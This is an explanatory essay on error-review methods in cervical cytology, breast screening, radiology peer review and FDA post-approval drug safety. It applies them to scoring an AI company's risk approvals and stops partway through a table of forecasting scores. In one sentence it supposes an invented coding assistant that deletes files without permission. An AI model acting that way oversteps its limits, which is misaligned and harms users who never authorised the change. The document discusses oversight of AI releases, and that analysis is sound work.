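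The other check is a lookback. When a patient is found to have cancer or a high-grade lesion (a serious precancerous change), the laboratory must review all of her negative slides that it still has from the previous five years. If it finds a mistake that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor and correct the report. Laboratories must keep slides for five years, according to *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories* (1997), a report from the CDC, the US public health agency, so the earlier slides are usually available.

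The regulations also require laboratories to score each screener by comparing their results with the laboratory's overall figures and looking for the reasons for any differences. A supervisor uses the 10 percent review to set each screener's daily slide limit, which cannot exceed the legal maximum of 100, and reassesses each screener's limit at least every six months. A screener who scores poorly may therefore be given fewer slides rather than a reprimand.

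According to New York State's Wadsworth Center (2015), the 10 percent review isn't required of a laboratory that employs only pathologists, who read the smears themselves. Such a laboratory still needs a program for detecting errors, including a review of old negatives. An AI company might be tempted to make a similar exception for its approvers, who are often its most senior people.

### Why the two checks give different numbers

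Rereading a random sample of negative slides gives an estimate of how often a negative result is wrong. In CDC's example, a laboratory finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000, then rereads the other 980 and finds five more. Its false omission rate is 5 out of 980, or about 0.5 percent, and its false negative rate is 5 out of 25, or 20 percent. CDC thought manual screening could not get the false negative rate below about 5 percent, and that a rate above 20 percent might indicate a problem. It wanted second readers to work the way the original screeners did, because an exhaustive search would not replicate routine screening.

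In a lookback, reviewers reread the old slides of a woman now known to have serious disease, to check whether the laboratory missed something. Those slides are much more likely than average to have been misread. One state laboratory in CDC's summary of past studies reread slides in both ways, and counted a negative as wrong if the second reader saw even atypical cells of uncertain importance.

| Negative slides reread | Found abnormal |
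|---|---|
| Random sample from one year | 0.7% |
| All slides from high-risk patients in one year | 1.5% |
| Slides from the five years before a diagnosis of serious disease | 13.6% |

The lookback found about 19 times as many errors per slide as the random sample, so it is a much quicker way to collect mistakes to learn from. But 13.6 percent is not the laboratory's error rate, because the lookback left out women who stayed healthy, including any whose missed lesion went away by itself.

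Researchers have often confused the false negative rate with the share of negative slides that turn out to be abnormal. CDC found published false negative rates from under 1 percent to 93 percent, but some were really that share, and some came from lookbacks or high-risk patients. Results also depend heavily on what counts as an error. In a lookback by 312 laboratories, second readers found a precancerous lesion or cancer on 10.1 percent of 3,762 slides, or 19.9 percent if atypical cells counted too. By comparison, one independent laboratory's review of random samples covering more than a million slides over 15 years found errors in roughly 0.3 to 0.7 percent of them, which corresponded to a false negative rate of 4 to 11 percent.

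Neither check can find a lesion whose cells never reached the slide. If the clinician sampled the wrong spot, even a careful reader will call the slide normal. Rereading an AI company's risk file has the same limit if the original tests never drew out a dangerous ability.

Rereading everything is usually a poor use of time. In 1993, a Rhode Island hospital began reviewing almost 30,000 slides after federal inspectors found substantial deficiencies at its laboratory. The review found that 99.4 percent of the results had been right. When regulators close a laboratory, CDC's working group prefers to offer women a new smear, because it shows whether they are healthy now, though it can't show whether a lesion was already there three years ago. Similarly, an AI company worried about a model still in use should probably retest the model before rereading the old file.

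### Four errors in 400 slides

Suppose a laboratory calls 4,000 smears negative, rereads a random 400 of them, and finds four errors. Since it reread a tenth of the slides, the best estimate of the total is 4 ÷ 0.10, or 40 errors. It has corrected four, which leaves about 36 among the 3,600 slides that nobody reread.

That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about 12 errors to about 100. If there were 12 errors in total, a random tenth of the slides would include four or more of them about one time in 40, and if there were 100, it would include four or fewer about as often.

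Suppose the laboratory also correctly identified 200 abnormal smears. Its estimated false negative rate is 40 out of 240, or 17 percent, but the range is about 6 to 33 percent. The four errors could have come from a laboratory that is nearly as good as manual screening allows or from one that CDC would want investigated.

The estimate of 40 also assumes a random sample, but the US rule requires laboratories to add slides from high-risk patients. Suppose 500 of the 4,000 negatives came from high-risk women. The laboratory rereads 100 of those and 300 of the other 3,500, and finds two errors in each group. It should estimate 10 errors among the high-risk slides and about 23 among the rest, for a total of 33. It can make this estimate only if it recorded which slides it chose at random and which it chose because of the patient.

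The second reader will also miss some errors. If she catches 80 percent of them, the four she found suggest five in the sample and 50 in total.

Four errors are far too few to compare screeners. If five equally good screeners had each read 80 of the 400 slides, the chance that at least one of them made two or more of the four errors would be 81 percent. That screener would, by chance, have an apparent error rate of at least 2.5 percent, compared with 1 percent for the whole laboratory.

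### Cancers found between mammograms

Breast screening programs do a similar lookback. Many invite women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two years. If a doctor diagnoses cancer after a normal mammogram and before the next scheduled one, it is called an interval cancer. Reviewers then re-examine the earlier image to decide whether the original reader should have seen the cancer.

Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, describe the usual classes of interval cancer. A true interval cancer is visible on the image taken at diagnosis but not on the earlier one. A missed cancer, or false negative, was visible on the earlier image, but the reader overlooked or misinterpreted it. A cancer is classed as "minimal signs" if the earlier image shows something subtle that probably didn't justify calling the woman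 back. An occult cancer doesn't show on either image. Most of the studies Houssami and Hunter reviewed classed 20 to 25 percent of interval cancers as missed.

A Spanish study of about 1.5 million mammograms, *Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes*, fits that range. Of 1,012 interval cancers, radiologists classed 489 as true interval, 235 as missed, 174 as minimal signs and 114 as occult. All 1,012 were outcome errors, but the radiologists attributed only the missed cancers, 23 percent of the total, to the reader.

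If the program's unclassified interval cancers were similar to the classified ones, its readers missed two to three cancers per 10,000 mammograms. The total must be higher, because a missed cancer that causes no symptoms may turn up at the next routine mammogram, and an interval-cancer review would not include it.

Many more cancers can be visible on the earlier image than were missed. *Tumour growth rate and invasive interval cancer characteristics*, a UK review of 476 interval cancers, found that 59 percent were visible on the earlier mammogram. But reviewers classed only 5 percent of the 476 as suspicious and 25 percent as showing minimal signs. The other 29 percent were visible to someone who knew where to look, but the reviewers still considered those images normal or benign.

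Knowing about the cancer can change the classification, as research on hindsight bias suggests. Houssami and Hunter describe a test of this by Ciatto and colleagues, who had six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms three times, two weeks apart, with more information each time. Twenty of the mammograms came from women who later had interval cancers.

| What the radiologists knew | Cancers classed as missed, average | Range among the six | Minimal signs, average |
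|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about interval cancers | 24% | 10–40% | 6% |
| That they were reviewing interval cancers | 33% | 20–55% | 10% |
| What the mammogram at diagnosis showed | 42% | 35–50% | 20% |

With full information, the radiologists blamed the original reader for about eight of the 20 cancers rather than five. Some of the increase may have come from their familiarity with the images by the third reading. They also agreed with each other more once they had seen the answer, so a company shouldn't treat close agreement among informed reviewers as proof that they are right.

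In a Spanish study, *Poor Cervical Cancer Screening Attendance and False Negatives*, reviewers reread 61 negative smears from women who later had cervical cancer and 122 from women without cervical disease. They confirmed all 122 as negative but changed 16 (27 percent) of the 59 usable smears from the cancer patients to abnormal. Fifteen of those 16 showed only atypical cells. Under the stricter definition that CDC recommends for outside reviews, only one or two of the 16 would probably count as errors.

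*Reasons for truly negative cytology reports* (Macios, Komerska and Nowakowski, 2023), a Polish audit of negative smears that preceded cervical cancer, mixed in two other slides for each one under review. Three pathologists reread the whole set independently, and a verdict needed at least two of them to agree. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* took the simpler precaution of having reviewers look at the screening image before they saw the one taken at diagnosis. An AI company could similarly have reviewers rate the original risk file before reading the incident report.

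Reviews with full information are still common. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports that in August 2025, three Norwegian radiologists reviewed interval cancers with the biopsy-confirmed location and the treatment reports available. Such a review is a sensible way to learn what early cancers look like, but a poor way to decide whether the original reader did a bad job.

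### Scoring earlier scans with RADPEER

In 2002 the American College of Radiology (ACR) introduced RADPEER, a program in which radiologists score one another's past readings. Radiologists looking at a new scan often check the patient's older ones anyway. According to ACR's *RADPEER* page, they can then form an opinion of the earlier interpretation and submit a score for it.

A score of 1 means agreement. ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* defines a 2 as an understandable miss and a 3 as something the first reader should have got right most of the time. The letter "b" after either score means the mistake was likely to be clinically significant. The scale grades how excusable an error was separately from how much it mattered, and this separation would also be useful for risk judgments.

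The error rate a review finds depends heavily on its method. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites RADPEER studies in which reviewers disagreed with 2.9 to 4.4 percent of earlier readings, but its own pilot found only 0.7 percent. In *Interobserver Agreement in the Interpretation of Outpatient Head CT Scans* (2015), neuroradiologists read 119 randomly selected scans twice, each time without seeing the other reading. The two readings contradicted each other in 15.1 percent of cases, though a contradiction doesn't show which reader was wrong or whether the mistake would have affected the patient.

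American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reported a significant error rate of 3 to 4 percent, up to ten times the rate reported by internal RADPEER reviews. The foundation conducts external reviews, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Outside reviewers aren't always much stricter. In one mammography study covered by Houssami and Hunter, an outside panel classed 18.4 percent of 103 interval cancers as missed, and an internal panel classed 17.4 percent as missed. Both panels read the images blind, mixed with normal ones, which may have mattered more than where the reviewers worked.

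There is better evidence that the design of the review affects what people report. *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase* (Yacoub, Obara and Bova, 2019) examines a tool that prompted radiologists to review randomly chosen older scans and removed the first reader's name. Among the 24 radiologists who adopted it, the average rate of significant discrepancies rose from 0.19 percent to 0.93 percent. The 14 who didn't adopt it reported none before or after. The study covered only four months before and four months after the change at a single institution, but the increase seems much more likely to reflect more reporting than a real fivefold rise in mistakes.

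In the smear example, under-reporting of that size would put the true number of errors well outside the estimated range of 12 to 100. If reviewers had reported only a fifth of the errors they could have found, the laboratory would have about 200 errors rather than 40. The range accounts for sampling error but not for reviewers' reluctance to criticize colleagues.

Radiologists admit to this reluctance. Chaudhry, Del Gaizo and colleagues surveyed participating practices in 2018 for *Forty-One Million RADPEER Reviews Later*. Radiology Business reports that 31 percent of respondents thought their practices under-reported significant discrepancies, while 44 percent did not. Asked about radiologists' typical concerns, 56 percent mentioned that lawyers might obtain the reviews for malpractice suits, 52 percent fear of being graded by peers, and 35 percent the awkwardness of judging senior colleagues.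 Staff at an AI company who had to score their chief executive's risk judgments would presumably feel at least as awkward.

The scores were also unreliable. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 radiologists used RADPEER to score 25 cases already identified as discrepant. Their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.11). Kappa rose to 0.20 when the only question was whether a case scored high enough to need further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, they disagreed about whether there had been a discrepancy at all. Agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of scans, most of which are uncontroversial, but the disputed cases determine someone's score.

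### Peer learning and the case for keeping scores

Many radiologists now prefer peer learning, in which colleagues discuss mistakes to learn from them, without scoring anyone. Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, concluded that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown that scoring was a valid measure of radiologists' performance or had a meaningful effect on it. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* adds that scoring very rarely identified a poor performer, and that departments reported more errors after they switched to peer learning.

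Jason Itri and colleagues compared random and nonrandom peer review in an abdominal imaging department with ten radiologists. According to Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review*, nearly 1,700 random reviews in a year found 44 minor discrepancies and no significant or major ones. When radiologists instead submitted errors they had come across, for discussion at a regular conference, they collected 190 cases in a year, of which 94 were significant and 36 major.

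Itri and colleagues' reasons for why scored review found so little included random selection, the lack of blinding, and poor agreement between reviewers. Random selection can't be the main reason if the American Medical Foundation's figures are anywhere near right for this department. At a rate of 3 percent, 1,700 random reviews should have turned up about 50 significant errors, so it's more likely that the reviewers didn't notice the errors or didn't report them.

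Peer learning also can't replace measurement, because the 190 submitted cases, like those in a hospital conference, don't give an error rate. If the number rose to 250 the next year, the department might be making more errors or reporting them more honestly.

Scoring has defenders, and anonymity addresses some of the complaints. Pyatt, a radiologist who administers RADPEER at Chambersburg Hospital, told Diagnostic Imaging that his reports to hospital administrators identify doctors only by a code number. He can break the results down by person and type of scan, and compare his hospital with unaffiliated ones. In the 2018 survey, 76 percent of respondents said they used RADPEER to improve safety and quality, but 92 percent said they used it to meet accreditation requirements. ACR's *RADPEER* (2019) guidance makes active peer review a condition of accreditation for several kinds of imaging,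 and someone who mainly wants to meet that condition can do so by agreeing with nearly every reading they review.

Yacoub and colleagues' results also suggest that some of RADPEER's faults came from the way hospitals ran it. Choosing scans at random and hiding the reader's name takes little effort, and an AI company could do the same with most of its old risk files.

ACR announced a replacement for the summer of 2026, RADPEER QI, which combines scored review and peer learning. Advocates of peer learning generally want to keep the two separate and use another process to find unusually poor performers, because people may stop submitting cases that they think could affect someone's score.

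## Drug safety after approval

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug, it lets thousands or millions of people take a product that companies have tested on far fewer. That makes drug approval a closer comparison to releasing an AI model than a radiologist's judgment of one patient's scan. The FDA expects some dangers to appear only later, so it orders further studies, collects reports of harm, and can add warnings or take a drug off the market. About three in ten new drugs face a serious safety action within ten years. Most of these actions don't show that the approval was a mistake, so the figure isn't the FDA's error rate.

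### What the trials can't show

The FDA has traditionally wanted at least two well-controlled trials, according to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, but it often accepts less. KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026) summarizes Stanford research finding that more than two-thirds of the drugs approved in 2024 relied on a single study. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

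A trial with 1,000 patients will usually miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one in 5,000 people who take it. There is an 82 percent chance that none of the 1,000 patients who take it in the trial will develop liver failure. Once a million people have taken the drug, about 200 of them will have suffered liver failure, even if everyone involved in the approval did their job properly.

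When a trial of 1,000 patients finds no cases of some harm, the FDA can be 95 percent confident only that the harm affects fewer than about three in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, the invented coding assistant that never deleted anything without permission in 400 test sessions could still do so in as many as seven of every 1,000 sessions.

### Studies that the FDA orders

The FDA can require a company to run more studies after approval, such as to measure a known serious risk or to follow up early signs of a new one. Companies must report every year on each unfinished study. According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024, the agency had not received 101 of the 750 annual reports due that year (13 percent) by the time the year ended.

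RAPS's *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* reports that, in the same data, 1,147 of 1,636 open required studies, or 70 percent, were on schedule. But the FDA counts studies that haven't begun and aren't yet due to begin as on schedule, so more than 30 percent of the studies that should be running are late. An AI company could make its published record of on-time re-reviews look better in the same way, by including those not yet due. The FDA generally measures delay against the original schedule, so a drug company usually can't stop being late by choosing a new date.

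Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes a required study that came too late to help. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a set of rare autoimmune diseases, although some of its own experts objected that the safety data was limited. It required the manufacturer to run a long safety study of 300 patients, but by autumn 2025 the study had enrolled 21. The FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases in which the drug possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the side effects the study was supposed to examine. The agency now wants Tavneos off the market. According to Citeline's *Post-Marketing Regulation & Studies*, Amgen, which sells the drug, declined to withdraw it voluntarily, so the FDA may have to use a slower formal process.

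An approver who approves a drug on condition that a study is run later is also predicting that the study will happen. That prediction is easy to score, and for Tavneos someone could have scored it well before anyone knew how often the drug damaged livers.

### Reports of harm and the missing count of users

Most early warnings come from adverse-event reports, in which a doctor, patient or company tells the FDA that someone was harmed after taking a drug. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, while manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The system is cheap and covers every drug on the market, but the reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm.

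Suppose the FDA receives 50 reports of liver failure in people taking drug A and 100 in people taking drug B. If 100,000 people take A and a million take B, the reported rate for A is five times as high, even though B has more reports. The reports don't include the number of users. They also leave out unreported cases, so A's 50 reports could mean 500 cases if doctors report one in ten, or 2,500 if they report one in fifty. News coverage of a danger can prompt doctors to report more, so a rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean a rise in harm.

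Doctors are especially unlikely to report a harm that is common even without the drug. A doctor will probably suspect a new drug if a patient's skin peels off a week after the first dose, but may not think of the painkiller if a 65-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack. Vioxx, an arthritis drug, left the market in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attack and stroke. *Annotation analysis for testing drug safety signals using unstructured clinical notes* notes that it had been on sale for years despite murmurings about its side effects.

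In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a national system that uses health care data to find such risks, and the agency launched the Sentinel Initiative the following year. This is active surveillance, in which investigators search existing records for harm instead of waiting for someone to suspect a drug and report it. Insurance claims, for example, show who filled a prescription and who later went to hospital. Investigators might compare 200,000 people who started a new drug with 200,000 similar people who started an older one. If 40 people in the first group and 10 in the second went to hospital with liver failure, the new drug's rate would be four times as high, with 15 extra cases per 100,000 users.

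Insurance claims don't cover people outside the participating insurers, and a billing code may not match what was wrong with the patient. Doctors may give a new drug to sicker people, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Investigators also have to decide which harms to look for.

AI companies are better placed than the FDA to do active surveillance, because a company that runs its own models can count every conversation. Public databases of AI incidents, like adverse-event reports, don't record total use, so they can't be used to calculate how often incidents happen. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts was an example of active surveillance, but its monitoring records had left out the contractors' traffic, much as insurance claims leave out uninsured patients.

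### New drugs from 2001 to 2010

Nicholas Downing and colleagues measured how often the FDA took a serious safety action after approving a drug. Healio's *Almost one-third of FDA-approved therapeutics had postmarket safety events* (2017) reports that they followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living cells or organisms) that the agency approved from 2001 through 2010. Follow-up ran until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years.

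The study found 123 safety events: three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent warning on a drug's label) and 59 safety communications (public notices about newly recognized risks). These events affected 32 percent of the drugs, or about 71. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

Some features known at approval went with more events, after adjustment for the others:

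| Feature | Relative rate of safety events | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Treats a psychiatric disease | 3.78 | 1.77–8.06 |
| Received accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15–4.21 |
| Is a biologic | 1.93 | 1.06–3.52 |
| Approved near the review deadline | 1.90 | 1.19–3.05 |
| Reviewed in under 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24–0.87 |

The ranges are wide, and several only just exclude the possibility of no difference. The figure for quick reviews is evidence against the idea that speed itself is dangerous. The FDA probably finishes quickly when the evidence is clear, so the drugs it approves fastest may have the fewest safety problems left to discover.

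*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, a later study by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, covered more drugs and did not confirm every association. Of 560 drugs approved from 2001 through 2019, 130 (23.2 percent) had safety actions. Among the more recent approvals, biologics tended to go longer than other drugs before a first action, which is difficult to reconcile with Downing's result. Reviews of more than 400 days, however, were associated with earlier actions.

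Doernberg and colleagues mainly asked whether the 2007 law had made a difference. Within five years of approval, the FDA had acted on 20.7 percent of the drugs approved before the law took effect and 14.4 percent of those approved after. The gap could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it could mean that newer drugs were safer, that the agency missed more problems, or that it had become less willing to issue warnings. Among drugs the FDA acted on within five years, the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. This is more encouraging because it suggests the FDA was finding those problems sooner.

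The choice of which safety events to count affects the rate more than any of these differences. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 and finds later safety actions for 36 of them, or 69 percent. Fricker reports that cancer and blood disease drugs had the lowest rate in Downing's study, at 21.4 percent, compared with 60 percent for psychiatric drugs. Most of the gap between 69 and 21.4 percent comes from ordinary additions to the warnings section of the label, which the cancer study included. Counting only Downing's three kinds of event would leave at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23 percent.

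### Why a new warning doesn't prove a mistake

When the FDA approves a drug, it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. A later warning usually means that one of the risks is larger than the agency thought, but the benefits may still outweigh it. Suppose a heart drug prevents 50 deaths for every 10,000 people who take it, and the FDA believes that it causes two. Several years later, the agency learns that it causes eight. The FDA should add a boxed warning so that doctors can avoid prescribing the drug to the patients most at risk. But the drug still prevents 42 more deaths than it causes, and the agency would have approved it even if it had known the true risk. The warning corrects the risk rating without changing the decision to approve the drug. Anthropic's correction of its February rating from very low to low probably left its decision unchanged too.

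The FDA also approves drugs knowing that it will learn more about their safety later. An official who had given each of Downing's 222 drugs a 30 percent chance of a later safety event would have expected about 67 affected drugs. About 71 were affected, so the official's estimates would have been well calibrated, and it would be odd to count those 71 approvals as mistakes.

Some warnings turn out to be wrong, or at least unnecessary. The labels of several obesity drugs warned of suicidal thoughts, but Citeline reports that the FDA has since reviewed the evidence, found no increased risk, and asked the manufacturers to remove the warnings. Anyone who had scored the approvals by counting warnings would have had to revise the scores.

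Withdrawals are better evidence that an approval was wrong. Downing and colleagues found only three, so the false omission rate for these 222 approvals would be 1.4 percent if only safety withdrawals counted as wrong approvals, and 32 percent if any of the three events did. The 1.4 percent could be too low, because a drug can do more harm than good for years without anyone proving it. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), Downing said the analysis couldn't show whether the FDA was identifying the "right number" of safety events. The FDA also issues the warnings, so the agency that approved a drug largely decides whether the approval will later look bad. An AI company would have the same control over how its past decisions looked if it were the only one re-rating them.

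### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has promised to decide most applications by a deadline. In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues published a study suggesting that the deadlines were making approvals less safe. Drugs approved shortly before the deadline had a 14 percent chance of a later boxed warning or safety withdrawal, compared with 3 percent for other drugs.

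The FDA objected almost immediately. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency couldn't reproduce the study's numbers and sent a detailed letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published them. Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, added that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, there would be few other drugs to compare with those approved near the deadline.

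Carpenter published a correction that summer. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out "four or five" boxed warnings, but said that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the new figures for 1993 to 2005, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved soon before a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others.

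After the correction, the near-deadline drugs had three times the rate of other drugs, down from nearly five times. The percentages imply only about 13 affected drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a handful of missed warnings could change the result this much. The remaining gap is still too large to attribute easily to chance. Only 28 percent of the drugs in the corrected data and 24 percent of those in Downing's study were near the deadline, so Throckmorton and Carpenter probably meant different things by "just before".

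Downing and colleagues later found nearly twice the usual rate of safety events among near-deadline approvals. This supports Carpenter's finding, but the two studies are not fully independent because both included drugs approved from 2001 to 2005. Neither study can show that the deadline caused the problems. Reviewers may miss things because they hurry as the deadline approaches, but difficult applications may also take all the time available, and those drugs may be more dangerous however long the review takes.

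Anthropic acknowledged similar time pressure over its August risk report. An AI company could check whether its rushed approvals turned out worse, but only if each file recorded the planned release date and when the approver received the evidence. The company should also publish the list of errors it counted, because Carpenter and the FDA each found mistakes in the other's records even though both were counting public events.

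### Approvals that wait for proof

Under accelerated approval, which began in 1992, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign that it works, such as a shrinking tumor. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients live longer or better. The first approval can depend on very little evidence. *Comparison of Duration of Postapproval vs Pivotal Trials for Therapeutic Agents* reports that, for 32 drug uses, the median number of patients was 164 before approval and 520 in the confirmatory trials. A side effect that affects one patient in 100 has a 19 percent chance of not appearing among 164 people.

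The confirmatory trial mostly tests whether the drug works, so a failed trial points to a different kind of error than an unexpected danger does. But the trial is the closest thing in drug regulation to a resolution criterion, because everyone knows from the start that it will follow and roughly what it has to show.

Many of these trials finish late. HCPLive describes a study in which 54 of 100 trials completed or due by September 2021 missed their deadlines. In 2022, the health department's inspector general reported that 35 of the 104 drugs with incomplete trials were behind their original completion dates. That share is lower, but the 104 included some drugs whose trials were not yet due.

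The results are also hard to summarize in one number. In *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals*, which covers 1992 to 2025, companies had verified the benefit for 60 percent of approved uses, 14 percent had been withdrawn, and 26 percent were still in trials. The final failure rate would be 14 percent if every unfinished trial succeeded and 40 percent if they all failed. Leaving out the unfinished trials gives 19 percent, but that is probably too low. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 cancer uses that eventually won full approval, the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest, so the unfinished trials are likely to include a larger share of less beneficial drugs. An AI company should expect a similar bias if approvers put off the re-reviews they are most worried about, and should report overdue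 re-reviews separately.

The FDA sometimes gives a drug full approval without evidence that it helps patients live longer or better. Edward Cliff and colleagues at Harvard studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on an accelerated basis from 2013 to 2017. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 43 percent had shown such a clinical benefit, while the FDA had given 63 percent full approval, so at least nine of the 46 got full approval without showing one. Companies had withdrawn 22 percent, and 15 percent were still in trials after a median of 6.3 years.

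The FDA sometimes openly approves a drug despite a failed trial. Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease, improved children's scores on a 34-point movement scale by only 0.65 points more than a placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. The agency gave it full approval for children who could walk, partly because families valued improvements on secondary measures that the trial had not been designed to test. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) describes this case and the deaths from liver failure that followed. The FDA may have had good reasons, but someone scoring the original accelerated approval could call it a success because the drug won full approval or a failure because the trial missed its main goal.

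### What changed in 2022

In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, after its advisory committee of outside experts had voted against ordinary approval. Three of the committee's members then resigned. Congress responded in December 2022 with a law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval. An early start matters because patients who can get a drug by prescription have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. The law also lets the FDA withdraw a drug faster if the trial fails, and it requires companies to report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year.

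Companies have formally fought a withdrawal only three times. Under the old rules, the process took 11 months for Avastin in breast cancer and 30 months for Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. It took seven months for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, under the new rules, which is an improvement but only one case.

The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. The increase began before the law passed, so the law can't explain all of it. Most companies gave up the approval when the agency asked. In September 2026, for example, the FDA withdrew Zepzelca's approval for some patients with lung cancer after its confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival. The drug remains available for another use (Attobrah 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung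 Cancer*).

Overdue trials seem to be running less late than in 2021. The study in HCPLive found 24 incomplete trials past their deadlines in September 2021, with a median delay of 1.8 years. In *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, Dardouri and DiStefano also found 24 overdue trials in January 2026, but the median delay was about 4.6 months, though one trial was almost five years late. The comparison is rough because the two studies chose their trials differently.

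### Nobody seems to score the reviewers

All of this research scores drugs, approval routes or the agency as a whole. No published study seems to score individual FDA reviewers or advisory-committee members by comparing their judgments with what happened later.

The health department's inspector general did something fairly similar when it went back over 24 accelerated approvals. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* identifies problems with three of them, for Aduhelm, Makena and Exondys 51, which treats the same muscle disease as Elevidys. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* adds that the FDA had approved all three despite concerns from its own reviewers or outside advisers, and had kept no record of some meetings with the companies. Two of the drugs later left the market and the third's confirmatory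 trial is late, according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025). But the inspector general judged whether the FDA had followed a sound process and did not score anyone.

Three controversial drugs can't show whether the FDA's skeptics are usually right, though the people who objected to these three look good in hindsight. Key FDA staff had a strong case against Exondys 51 before the agency approved it. They thought the drug would need to raise a missing muscle protein to at least 10 percent of its normal level, and in trials the level stayed below 1 percent. A fair score would also need to include every objection to a drug that went on to work well, and every drug that reviewers kept off the market. Nobody can observe what those rejected drugs would have done.

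Someone could probably assemble part of that record, since the FDA publishes many of its internal reviews, including the objections to Tavneos. But the numbers for each reviewer would be small. If a reviewer works on ten approved drugs, each with Downing's 32 percent chance of a later safety event, the reviewer will usually have between one and six events by luck alone. Reviewers also specialize. At the rates in Downing's study, a reviewer who handled psychiatric drugs would have almost three times as many events as an equally good colleague who handled cancer drugs.

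### Drugs stay the same, but models change

A Tavneos capsule sold in 2026 contains the same active ingredient as one sold in 2021. Liver damage in 2026 is therefore evidence about the risk that the FDA accepted in 2021, and each new patient adds to that evidence. Downing and colleagues could follow the products they studied for a median of 11.7 years because those products did not change.

Downing's median delay of 4.2 years is longer than most AI models stay in use, so an AI company that waited as long as the FDA often has to would be collecting evidence about a product it no longer sold. Companies can also change a model's filters, give it new tools, or open it to different users without releasing a new model. If someone comes to harm, investigators first have to find out whether the cause was already there when the approver signed off.

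The use of a drug can also change after approval, as doctors start giving it to different patients. Cliff and colleagues looked at cancer drugs that had moved from accelerated to full approval and found that the approved use had changed in 62 percent of cases, often to cover patients at an earlier stage of treatment. A good result in the new patients doesn't show that the FDA was right about the original ones. Similarly, a reassuring test of this year's AI model is weak evidence that last year's model was rated correctly.

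Unlike a drug regulator, an AI company that keeps an exact copy of the old model can run new tests on it years later, as many times as it likes, without putting a patient at risk. It would also have to keep the filter settings and the list of who had access. Anthropic's February error was in those, and a copy of the model alone would not have revealed it.

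## Scoring forecasters and intelligence analysts

Researchers have scored individual weather forecasters, intelligence analysts and volunteers in forecasting tournaments, but nobody seems to have done the same for the FDA's reviewers. The forecaster states a probability, someone later checks whether the event happened, and a formula combines the two into a score. An AI company could score its approvers the same way if their risk judgments came with probabilities. But most of the evidence that scoring works comes from events that are common and resolve within days or months, whereas serious harm from an AI system is rare and slow to appear.

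### Fifty calls and one bad outcome

The most widely used formula is the Brier score. It counts the outcome *o* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and compares it with the stated probability *f*:

Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

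Logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower scores are again better. Suppose an approver judges 50 systems to be low-risk, and one of them causes harm. The table gives the scores of four such approvers, each of whom stated a single probability of harm for all 50 systems.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0200 | Infinite |
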